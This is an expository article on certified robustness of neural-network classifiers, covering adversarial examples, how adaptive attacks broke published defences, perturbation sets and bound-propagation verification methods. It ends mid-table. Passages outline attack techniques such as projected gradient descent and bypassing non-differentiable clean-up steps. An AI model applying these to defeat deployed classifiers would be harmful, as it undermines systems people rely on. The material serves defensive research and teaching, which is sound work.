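# Certified robustness of classifiers: what the guarantee covers, how it is computed and where it ends

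## What a robustness certificate promises

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. After ordinary training, a change to the input that no person would notice can change the class that the network returns. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that, for a particular input, no change within a stated limit will alter the class, including changes that nobody has tried.

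The field that produces such proofs is called certified robustness. Much of its early work on neural networks dates from 2017 and 2018, when better attacks repeatedly broke defences that had passed their own tests.

### Scores, margins and small changes

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, written f(x) for input x. The margin is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. When the input changes, the prediction stays the same as long as the original class still scores higher than every other class.

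An image x enters the network as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which is added to x to give x + δ. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number.

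*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of adversarial examples to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and co-workers showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by solving a minimisation problem to find the right perturbation. Christian Szegedy and co-workers found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

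Finding an adversarial example usually takes little computation. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the network's error most. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the original input, takes a step along the gradient, moves the result back within that distance if it has landed outside, and repeats.

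### Why passing the known attacks proved so little

Researchers responded with many defences, which they tested by running attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. One scheme added an extra class to the network and trained it to put adversarial examples there. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by an opponent who did not know it was in place. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack algorithm directly on the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

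A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine came with claims of robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven seemed strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. A typical defence of this kind adds a clean-up step in front of the network that no gradient can pass through. Because this step barely changes the image, an attacker can run it normally in the forward direction and treat it as doing nothing when computing gradients backwards. With this trick and two related ones, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the last one partly, within each paper's own limits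 on perturbation size. Accuracy under attack fell to 9% or less for the six, leaving aside the adversarial training that some of them added.

Adversarial training, which trains the network to classify adversarial examples correctly, held up better. On CIFAR-10 it kept 47% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The new attacks did not contradict the original claims about it.

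The obvious remedy was to test more rigorously with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the defences they picked, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. They concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated, which was slightly overstated, since *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles tailored attacks from reusable parts. For 10 of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the standard testing tool of the day, which had therefore overstated their robustness.

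*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that add "dummy" classes to the network. Standard attacks push the input towards the wrong class that is easiest to reach, which is a dummy class. They then stop and record a success, although reaching a dummy class does the defender no harm. As a result, they severely overestimate the defence's robustness.

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because a poor search can miss an adversarial example that exists within the limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how the tester applies them. Even many failed attacks don't prove that no such example exists. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none.

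### A statement about every point in a set

A certificate does. Let S(x) be the perturbation set of an input x, that is, all the altered versions of x that the guarantee is meant to cover. It might contain every image with legal pixel values within a given ℓ∞ distance of the original; how to choose it is a subject of its own. A certificate for x is a proof that

for all x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x).

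A certificate guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x). An attack searches for a counterexample, and a single one disproves the claim. Proving the claim by checking every image is impossible in practice because S(x) is too large. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image may move by up to 8 of its 256 levels in either direction, each has 17 possible values, and S(x) contains about 10^3780 images.

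Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, frame certification as a minimisation problem. For each rival class, the task is to find the correct class's smallest lead, or margin, over it anywhere in the set of allowed perturbations. If all these minima are above zero, no perturbation in the set can change the prediction. A proof doesn't need the exact minima, because a positive lower bound on each is enough. For example, if the true minimum lead is 0.8, a method that proves the lead never drops below 0.3 can certify the input, but a cruder method that proves only that it never drops below −0.2 cannot, even though the input is equally safe in both cases.

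A certification method is sound if it certifies an input only when no perturbation in the set can change the prediction. A method is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies an input or finds a perturbation that changes the prediction. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, write these properties as opposite implications, where "certified" implies "robust" for a sound method and "robust" also implies "certified" for a complete one.

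Soundness is essential because an unsound certificate is a false statement. But soundness alone is not enough. Li (2023) observes in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* that a method that never certifies anything is sound but useless. Completeness is computationally hard to achieve. For common networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the network grows. Most practical methods are therefore sound but incomplete, and when they fail to certify an input, it may or may not be robust. Even a complete method becomes incomplete when its user sets a time limit.

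If no adversarial example exists in S(x), no attacker can find one there with any existing or future attack. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every weight in the network, the defence, and the method that issued the certificate. Encryption usually offers a weaker guarantee, because its security rests on the assumption that certain computations are too slow to carry out. One family of certificates, randomized smoothing, relies on random sampling, however, so each of its certificates has a small, chosen probability of error, and the attacker must not be able to predict the random draws.

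The proof guarantees nothing outside the set, which may be small. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), randomized smoothing typically certifies radii smaller than changes that people cannot see.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

Computing a certificate for a linear classifier with two classes takes a few lines of arithmetic. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and returns the first class if the total is positive and the second otherwise. If the second class always has a score of zero, the total is the first class's margin.

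With weights w = (3, 4) and constant b = 0, the input x = (1, 1) has a score of 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7. How far must x move before the score reaches zero?

Under the ℓ2 norm, a step of a given length lowers the score most when it points directly opposite to the weight vector w. It then lowers the score by its length times the length of w, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score is 7, so the distance to the boundary is 7/5 = 1.4. The step to the boundary is (−0.84, −1.12), which leads to (0.16, −0.12), where the score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

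Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may move both coordinates at once, each by up to ε. Lowering both by ε reduces the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 7/7 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0, 0).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the ℓ2 distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary as |w·x + b| divided by the Euclidean length of w. For ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights. If the score w·x + b is 7 and w has length 5, any ℓ2 change shorter than 1.4 leaves the prediction the same, while a change of length 1.5 in the worst direction lowers the score to 7 − 7.5 = −0.5 and flips the prediction. The certified radius is the largest distance within which a method can prove that the prediction is constant. Here it equals the true distance to a change in prediction,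 so the method is complete as well as sound. For deep networks the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance.

A high score alone does not guarantee robustness. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the score at x to 70 but leaves the boundary 1.4 away. Robustness depends on the margin relative to how fast a change in the input can reduce it. This rate is the same everywhere in a linear classifier and can be calculated directly from the weights, but in a deep network it varies from one input to another. The main families of certification methods differ in how they bound it. Some bound the outputs of a trained network, some build the network so that the rate has a known limit, and others add random noise to the input and take a vote among the resulting predictions.

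The linear case also explains why random testing is misleading. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) showed that random noise must be on the order of √d times as large in ℓ2 norm as the smallest successful attack to change a linear classifier's prediction with even a small fixed probability, where d is the number of coordinates. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input. For the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so random noise ten times as large as the smallest successful attack would almost certainly leave the prediction unchanged.

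### Certified accuracy and the bracket around the truth

A certificate applies to a single input. To evaluate a whole model, researchers fix a perturbation set and measure the model's performance on a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under every attack the testers tried. Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test inputs correctly. A sound method certifies six of the nine, an attack changes the prediction on two, and the last is neither certified nor successfully attacked. Certified accuracy is then 60% and empirical robust accuracy is 70%.

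| What happened to the input | Inputs | Counts towards certified accuracy | Counts towards empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, certified | 6 | yes | yes |
| Correct, unresolved | 1 | no | yes |
| Correct, but an attack changed the prediction | 2 | no | no |
| Wrong from the start | 1 | no | no |
| Total | 10 | 6 (60%) | 7 (70%) |

The figure that matters is the accuracy under the worst attack that the set allows. It is at least 60%, because the proofs cover those six inputs, and at most 70%, because three inputs have already failed. Only one input is unresolved, so this accuracy must be either 60% or 70%. Neither bound can be worked out from the ordinary accuracy of 90%.

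For the same model, a stronger attack can lower the upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, as happened to the defences in the previous pages, and a tighter proof method can raise the lower bound. Sometimes the two bounds meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) applied a complete method to a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for every other one, so the accuracy under the worst attack is exactly 95.62% on that test set. This was the first exact figure of this kind for an MNIST classifier.

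A wide gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy is harder to interpret. If certified accuracy is 20% and empirical robust accuracy is 60%, we can't tell from those numbers alone whether the model is fragile in ways that no attack has yet exposed or robust but hard to certify.

### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees that f(x′) equals f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set, but it does not guarantee that f(x) is the true class of x. If a network classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, a certificate for that photograph guarantees that the network will also classify every perturbed version in the set as a cat. Certified accuracy accounts for this on a labelled test set by counting only predictions that are both correct and certified, but a deployed system has no labels to check its predictions against.

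In practice, the share of inputs with a certificate is much larger than certified accuracy, which counts only those that are also classified correctly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports both for ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of the images, but certified accuracy was 56.08%. About 14% of all images therefore had a valid certificate and a wrong label, which is one in five of those certified. At a radius of 0.75, the figures were 45.54% and 41.12%, so about one in ten certified images had a wrong label. Predictions certified at the larger radius were more often correct in this experiment, though the definition of a certificate doesn't require this.

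Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Nothing can change its prediction, so every input can be certified, even though the classifier is useless. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy would be 10% at any radius. Cullen and colleagues also argue that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked. Someone may have tampered with an input before a deployed system receives it, and an adversarial example can lie far enough inside the wrong class to be certified too. They warn that users who take a certificate as evidence of a clean input may be getting "security theater".

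A certificate can be useful even when an input's origin is unknown. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most r, and the input the model receives has a certificate of radius r. The clean original is within r of the received input, so the model would have put it in the same class. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the normal use of a certificate at deployment. The argument fails if the attacker moves the input by more than r, and no computation on the model can prove that this won't happen. The limit on the attacker is an assumption that the person deploying the system has to justify on other grounds.

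Robustness is often confused with certifiability, but Brau and colleagues stress that neither implies the other. A network trained on heavily altered examples may be very hard to fool even though no available method can prove it. Li, Xie and Li report this for models with strong empirical defences. Complete methods can show that small models of this kind are highly robust, but most incomplete methods cannot, and complete methods do not scale to large models. Conversely, the linear classifier above is certifiable at every input off its boundary, but at x = (0.01, 0.01) the score is 0.07 and the certified ℓ2 radius is only 0.014, so the prediction is fragile even though the certificate is exact.

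## Choosing the set of perturbations

Proving that a classifier withstands small changes requires first defining what "small" means and how to measure it. Brau and colleagues point out that both robustness and certification depend on this choice. A correct proof gives no protection against changes outside the perturbation set, including ones that an attacker can easily make. If the set includes changes that turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a certified classifier must give both pictures the same label and so gets at least one wrong.

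Most published certificates for images use a norm ball, which contains every input within a given distance of the original under some norm. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the 256 levels in a digital image are 1/255 apart. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore contains every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8 levels.

### Why norm balls became the standard

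Norm balls are easy to compute with. In an ℓ∞ ball, each input number varies independently within its own interval, so a program can start from a lower and an upper limit for each one. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the worst point in an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, as in the example with weights (3, 4). Attacks that use projected gradient descent can move a point back into an ℓ∞ ball just by clipping each number, and into an ℓ2 ball just by shrinking the perturbation. A ball also has only one adjustable number, its radius, so researchers can plot certified accuracy against it.

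Gaussian noise determines the shape of the set. Cohen and colleagues proved that if we know only how often the base classifier returns each class under this noise, the perturbations that a certificate can cover form exactly an ℓ2 ball. For any perturbation outside the ball, some base classifier with the same class frequencies would make the smoothed classifier change its prediction.

Researchers also used norm balls as a formal proxy for "too small to see". Adversarial examples had attracted attention because people could not tell them from the originals, and a limit on the norm was the simplest way to express that mathematically. According to Cohen and colleagues, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8, where a "pixel" is a single number. A change of k levels in each of n numbers has an ℓ2 length of k√n/255, so the same radius allows a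 drastic change to one number or faint changes to many.

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, customary in tests on CIFAR-10, does not keep perturbations invisible in images of 224 × 224 pixels. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people tried to pick out the perturbed images among 50 pictures of birds. The set contained ten original photographs and four attacked copies of each, with limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at the two lowest limits, but recognised a majority of the perturbed images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so someone glancing at a photograph would probably notice less.

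A perturbation can also have a large norm without making a visible difference. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel black and white squares sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes every pixel value by 255 levels, the maximum. Shifts and rotations of ordinary photographs are less extreme, but they often fall far outside the balls that researchers certify, so they need separate certificates.

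### Converting between norms

If a perturbation changes each of an input's d numbers by at most ε, its ℓ2 length is at most ε√d, with equality when every number changes by exactly ε. A certificate with ℓ2 radius r therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε only if ε√d is at most r, so the largest ℓ∞ ball it covers has radius r/√d.

| Colour image | Numbers (d) | √d | Largest ℓ2 distance in an ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 | Largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of 0.5 |
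|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 0.33/255 |

For the small image, neither ball contains the other. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 includes an image in which one number has moved by 127 levels, while the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows a change of at most 8. Nearly all of the ℓ∞ ball lies outside the ℓ2 ball, because a random point in the ℓ∞ ball is at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.0 from the center.

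On the larger image, the ℓ∞ ball inside the certificate has a radius of only a third of a level. A file with 256 levels can't record a change that small, so the ball contains no stored image except the original. The ℓ2 certificate still covers other changes, such as moving up to 16,256 of the 150,528 numbers by one level each. To cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8 levels, it would need a radius of 12.2. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy had already fallen to 12% at a radius of 3.0.

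Even within a single norm, the measured size of a perturbation depends on image resolution. If a 56 × 56 picture is enlarged to 224 × 224 by repeating each pixel 16 times, the same visible change has four times the ℓ2 length. Cohen and colleagues therefore call a fixed ℓ2 radius "less impressive" on the larger image. They add that larger images keep their content under more random noise, so one can aim for a larger radius when using randomized smoothing on them.

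Two models can rank differently by ℓ2 distance and ℓ∞ distance, so no conversion factor can always preserve their ranking. For example, one linear classifier for 32 × 32 images gives all 3,072 input values the same weight, 1/√3,072, and has a score of 1 at some input. A second gives one value a weight of 1, ignores the rest and has a score of 0.5. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the ℓ2 distances to the boundary are 1 and 0.5, and the first classifier looks twice as robust. The ℓ∞ distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 55.4 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. The ℓ∞ distances are therefore 0.018 and 0.5, or about 5 levels and 127 levels, and the second classifier looks almost 28 times as robust.

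All four distances are exact, so loose proofs do not explain the reversal. Certificates in different norms cannot be compared by radius. Converting a certificate to another norm gives a valid lower bound, though it can be very loose. For the second classifier, converting from ℓ2 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3 levels, when the true distance is 127.

### The set around the input that arrives

To measure certified accuracy, researchers start from clean test inputs and consider what an attacker could turn them into. A deployed system instead receives an input x̃ that someone may already have altered, so the set around x̃ must contain every x from which the attacker could have produced x̃. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set the inverse ball. For a norm ball, the inverse ball around x̃ is the same as the ordinary ball around x̃, because distance is the same in both directions. The earlier argument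 for using certificates at deployment relies on this symmetry.

The two sets differ, for example, when an attacker can only delete words from a text. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it contains the word "not" and positive otherwise. The attacker shortens "not good" to "good", which the classifier labels positive. If the system then checks every text it can make by deleting words from "good", it finds none that contains "not", so the certificate is valid, but it is useless because the original review is outside that set. The system should instead check the texts it can make by *inserting* words into "good". These include "not good", so the system would correctly issue no certificate.

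If an attacker can only insert words, the check must cover deletions. Zargarbashi and colleagues show that the sets for insertion and deletion are in general each other's inverse. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that edit distance, the smallest number of permitted edits that turns one text into another, isn't symmetric if the rules permit deletions but not insertions, or the reverse. If the rules permit insertions, deletions and substitutions, the set is its own inverse. A certificate for this set therefore also holds against an attacker who can only insert or only delete, but the proof has to cover many more texts than necessary, so fewer inputs will pass.

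The problem can also arise with ordinary numbers. Suppose an attacker can change a sensor reading by up to 10% of its value. A reading of 100 can become 90. But 10% of 90 is 9, so a set built by the same rule around 90 reaches only 99 and excludes the original reading of 100.

### Sets that contain other classes

A proof over a larger set covers more attacks, but the set can also include images that should get a different label. If the set around a handwritten 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, a certificate guarantees that the classifier gives both images the same label, so at least one of the labels is wrong.

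For images with values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is too large to be useful. The midpoint of any two such images is within 0.5 of each, so if both are certified at that radius, the classifier must give both images and their midpoint the same label. All certified images then share a single label, and certified accuracy can be no higher than that of a classifier that always returns the same class.

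Researchers have nevertheless certified classifiers at radii not far below that. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Florian Tramèr and co-workers, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of failure. A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes the model's prediction but not the true class, while an invariance-based one changes the true class but not the prediction. Ordinary certificates rule out sensitivity-based examples, but a certificate over a set so large that it includes inputs of a different true class guarantees that invariance-based examples exist.

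Researchers made invariance-based examples from MNIST digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.4. An algorithm produced some, and people drew others by hand with a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and their labels differed from the original for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

The team ran the same images through a model with a certified accuracy of 87%. On the automated examples, the model kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. A model that always kept the original label would be expected to agree with people at these same rates, because people kept that label on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof behind the certificates was valid, but it covered a set of perturbations that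 could change the digit shown. Certified accuracy could not reveal this because it uses the original image's label as the correct answer for every image in the set.

A better distance would solve the problem only if it were aligned with human labels. Tramèr and co-workers call a distance aligned if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class. If a distance is not aligned, some ball large enough to include a harmless change also includes a change of class. An aligned distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier, because with one labelled example of each class, you could classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

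MNIST at 0.4 is an extreme case, since each pixel may change by 40% of its range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the usual limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. The team counted an image as still valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as the classifier, often because the image now clearly showed something else. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

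Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the full set of attacked images, assuming they would correctly classify every image that the model did. Ratings from three members of the team are weak evidence for that figure. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the model, and a deliberate search for images whose true class changes might well find more of them. A certified accuracy of 100% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would therefore not be a sensible goal.

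Other studies suggest that such images appear mainly when the attacked model is robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), people named the main category in images that researchers had altered using neural networks. Small changes designed with an ordinary network hardly affected the answers. When the researchers used networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 and allowed changes of length 30, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original category. A change of that length, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, shifts each colour value by about 20 levels and is far larger than the certified radii discussed above.

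*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) offers an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. An attack on an ordinary classifier can exploit many features that are only weakly related to the true class, and changing them does not alter what the image shows. A robust classifier relies on features strongly related to the class, so an attack has to change those. As classifiers become more robust, a growing share of the images counted as failures within a fixed norm ball may therefore be images whose true class has changed.

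Perturbations that fool ordinary networks can also mislead people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people who saw images only briefly made more mistakes on adversarial ones. Most also did worse on these than on images with the same perturbation flipped, so lower image quality alone does not explain the effect.

Training has not removed the conflict between robustness to invariance-based adversarial examples and robustness to sensitivity-based ones. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at that time improved the first without reducing the second.

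### Who can change what, and where

The choice of set should start from the attacker's access. An attacker who edits an image file can slightly alter every number in it, while one who puts a sticker on a road sign can alter one region by any amount. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes the sticker attack. A loan applicant may be able to misstate an income but not a date of birth that the bank already holds, so the set should keep the date of birth fixed. Access also includes what the attacker knows. In the setting of Zargarbashi and colleagues, the system draws new randomized smoothing noise for every query so that the attacker can't predict it.

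Defining the set also requires choosing a representation in which to count changes. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives its certificates from randomly deleting tokens, and the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, determines what counts as a token. If a misspelling turns a one-token word into three tokens, it counts as three edits (one substitution and two insertions), so a radius of two edits would not cover it. Even a small edit distance can allow a large set of texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one substitution in a 100-token text can produce about five million different texts.

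The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a certificate can use a norm ball around those numbers as its set of perturbations. Huang and colleagues warn that certificates of this kind typically cover no edits to the text, however small. The ball may be too small to contain the embedding of any other word, and inserting a word changes the length of the whole sequence. The proof can therefore be correct but hold for points in the embedding space that no text produces.

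Preprocessing raises a similar difficulty for images, because a certificate computed at the network's input covers changes to the processed values, while an attacker usually alters the original file. If preprocessing can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most L, a certified radius of R after preprocessing guarantees a radius of R/L before it. For example, many systems divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If that is 0.25, the division multiplies all distances by 4, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at the network's input corresponds to a radius of 0.125 in the original pixels.

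Shrinking a photograph before classifying it can make the certified radius larger on the original than on the shrunken copy. If each new number is the average of a separate block of 16 old ones, ℓ2 distances shrink to at most a quarter of their original size, so a radius of 0.5 on the copy guarantees a radius of 2.0 on the original. If the program instead keeps one number from each block and discards the other 15, the radius stays at 0.5. A step that crops the image around a detected face may have no finite L, because a tiny change can shift the crop by a whole pixel. In that case, no radius computed after the crop carries over to the original photograph.

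For a sensor, the limit on the size of the set can come from the sensor's known error. For changes that people are not supposed to notice, it should come from tests with people on the same kind of image at the same resolution. It is best to fix the limit before computing certified accuracy, so that nobody can pick a radius that makes the model look good. To check that the set is not too large, people should label the most damaging images that an attack can find within it. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found an invalid image for about 7% of the test set.

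## Computing bounds for a trained network

Once the perturbation set is fixed, certifying a trained network means finding a positive lower bound on its margin over that set. The methods described here are deterministic and use no random sampling, so a correctly computed bound has no probability of being wrong.

For a linear classifier, the exact minimum takes one line of arithmetic. A neural network is harder because it applies a nonlinear function between linear steps. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. The neuron is called active if ReLU's input is positive and inactive if it is negative.

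A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how the main methods work:

a₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = ReLU(a₁)

a₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = ReLU(a₂)

margin = c − h₁ − h₂

Suppose each input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). If both neurons are active, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁. If only one is active, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, the sum is 0. The largest possible sum is 2, so the smallest margin is c − 2, and the prediction is safe whenever c is above 2. Here we can check every combination of active and inactive neurons, but a network with thousands of neurons has far too many to list, so practical methods start with bounds that take less computation.

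### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. In the example, a₁ and a₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and their sum is at most 4. The margin is therefore at least c − 4. With c = 3.5 this lower bound is −0.5, so there is no certificate, although the true minimum margin is 1.5.

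In general, a linear step has the form Wx + b, where W is a table of weights. If each input lies within a radius r of a center m, the outputs have center Wm + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can act on the lower and upper limits separately. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

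The bound of 4 is loose because it assumes that h₁ and h₂ can both reach 2 at once. That would require x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, so x₁ would have to be 2, which is outside the set. The intervals don't capture the dependence of both neurons on the same inputs. The excess width grows from layer to layer. For a deep network with ordinary training, the final intervals are usually too wide to certify anything, though a network can be trained to keep them narrow.

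### Linear bounds

A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of fixed numbers, so that the dependence on the inputs survives. Suppose a neuron's input a lies between l and u. If both limits have the same sign, the neuron is stable: it is always active or always inactive, and ReLU is exactly linear there. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. The smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u is then a triangle, given by

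h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, and h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is h ≤ a/2 + 1. Using it for both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do under interval bounds. The sum is at most 3, so with c = 3.5 the margin is at least 0.5 and the input is certified. With c = 2.5 the bound is −0.5 and the method fails to certify the input, although the true minimum is again positive.

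In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin in terms of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with its upper line if the coefficient is negative and a lower line if the coefficient is positive. It then substitutes the weighted sums that feed those neurons, which leaves an expression in the outputs of the layer before. It repeats these steps until it reaches the input, which gives a linear function A·x + d that lies below the margin everywhere in the set. The formula for a linear classifier's worst point in a ball then gives the minimum of this function. In the example with c = 3.5, the linear function is 1.5 − x₁, so the minimum is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

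*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced this scheme under the name CROWN, with suitable lines for ReLU and the smooth functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan. In 2019, Gagandeep Singh and co-workers published DeepPoly, which derives nearly the same bounds using the theory of program analysis. Both methods need the limits l and u for every neuron before they can construct its triangle. To compute these limits, the verifier treats each neuron in turn as the output, which takes most of the running time in a deep network.

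### Choosing the slopes

The upper line of the triangle is fixed, but the lower line can be any line αa with α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below ReLU. The best α depends on what the verifier is trying to bound. For the lower bound on h₁ + h₂ in the example, α = 0 gives the exact answer, 0, while α = ½ gives −1 and α = 1 gives −2. For h₁ − a₁/2, which equals |a₁|/2 and so is never negative, α = ½ gives the exact bound, 0, while α = 0 and α = 1 both give −1.

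CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. Fast-Lin, an older method that is a special case of CROWN, sets α to the slope of the upper line, which is ½ here. α-CROWN, from 2021, improves all the α values together by following the gradient of the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any point and keep the best bound it has found.

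In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same family of bounds from linear programming. Minimising the margin subject to all the triangles at once is a linear program, a standard problem with reliable solvers, but solving one for every rival class of every image is slow. Each linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any permitted values of the variables give a lower bound on the minimum of the first. Wong and Kolter found permitted values with a single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients in training. These values correspond to Fast-Lin's slope. With l and u held fixed, the best slopes give exactly the minimum of the linear program, so α-CROWN can be seen as a fast way of solving the dual.

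### Splitting into cases

With c = 2.5, no choice of slopes helps, because the bound of 3 used only the upper lines. The verifier can instead split the problem into two cases, a₁ ≤ 0 and a₁ ≥ 0. In the first case, h₁ is 0, so the sum is h₂, which is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5. In the second case, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the upper line for h₂ still gives a bound of 3 on the sum, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of a₂.

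| Case | h₁ + h₂ | Largest value | Margin is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ ≤ 0 | h₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
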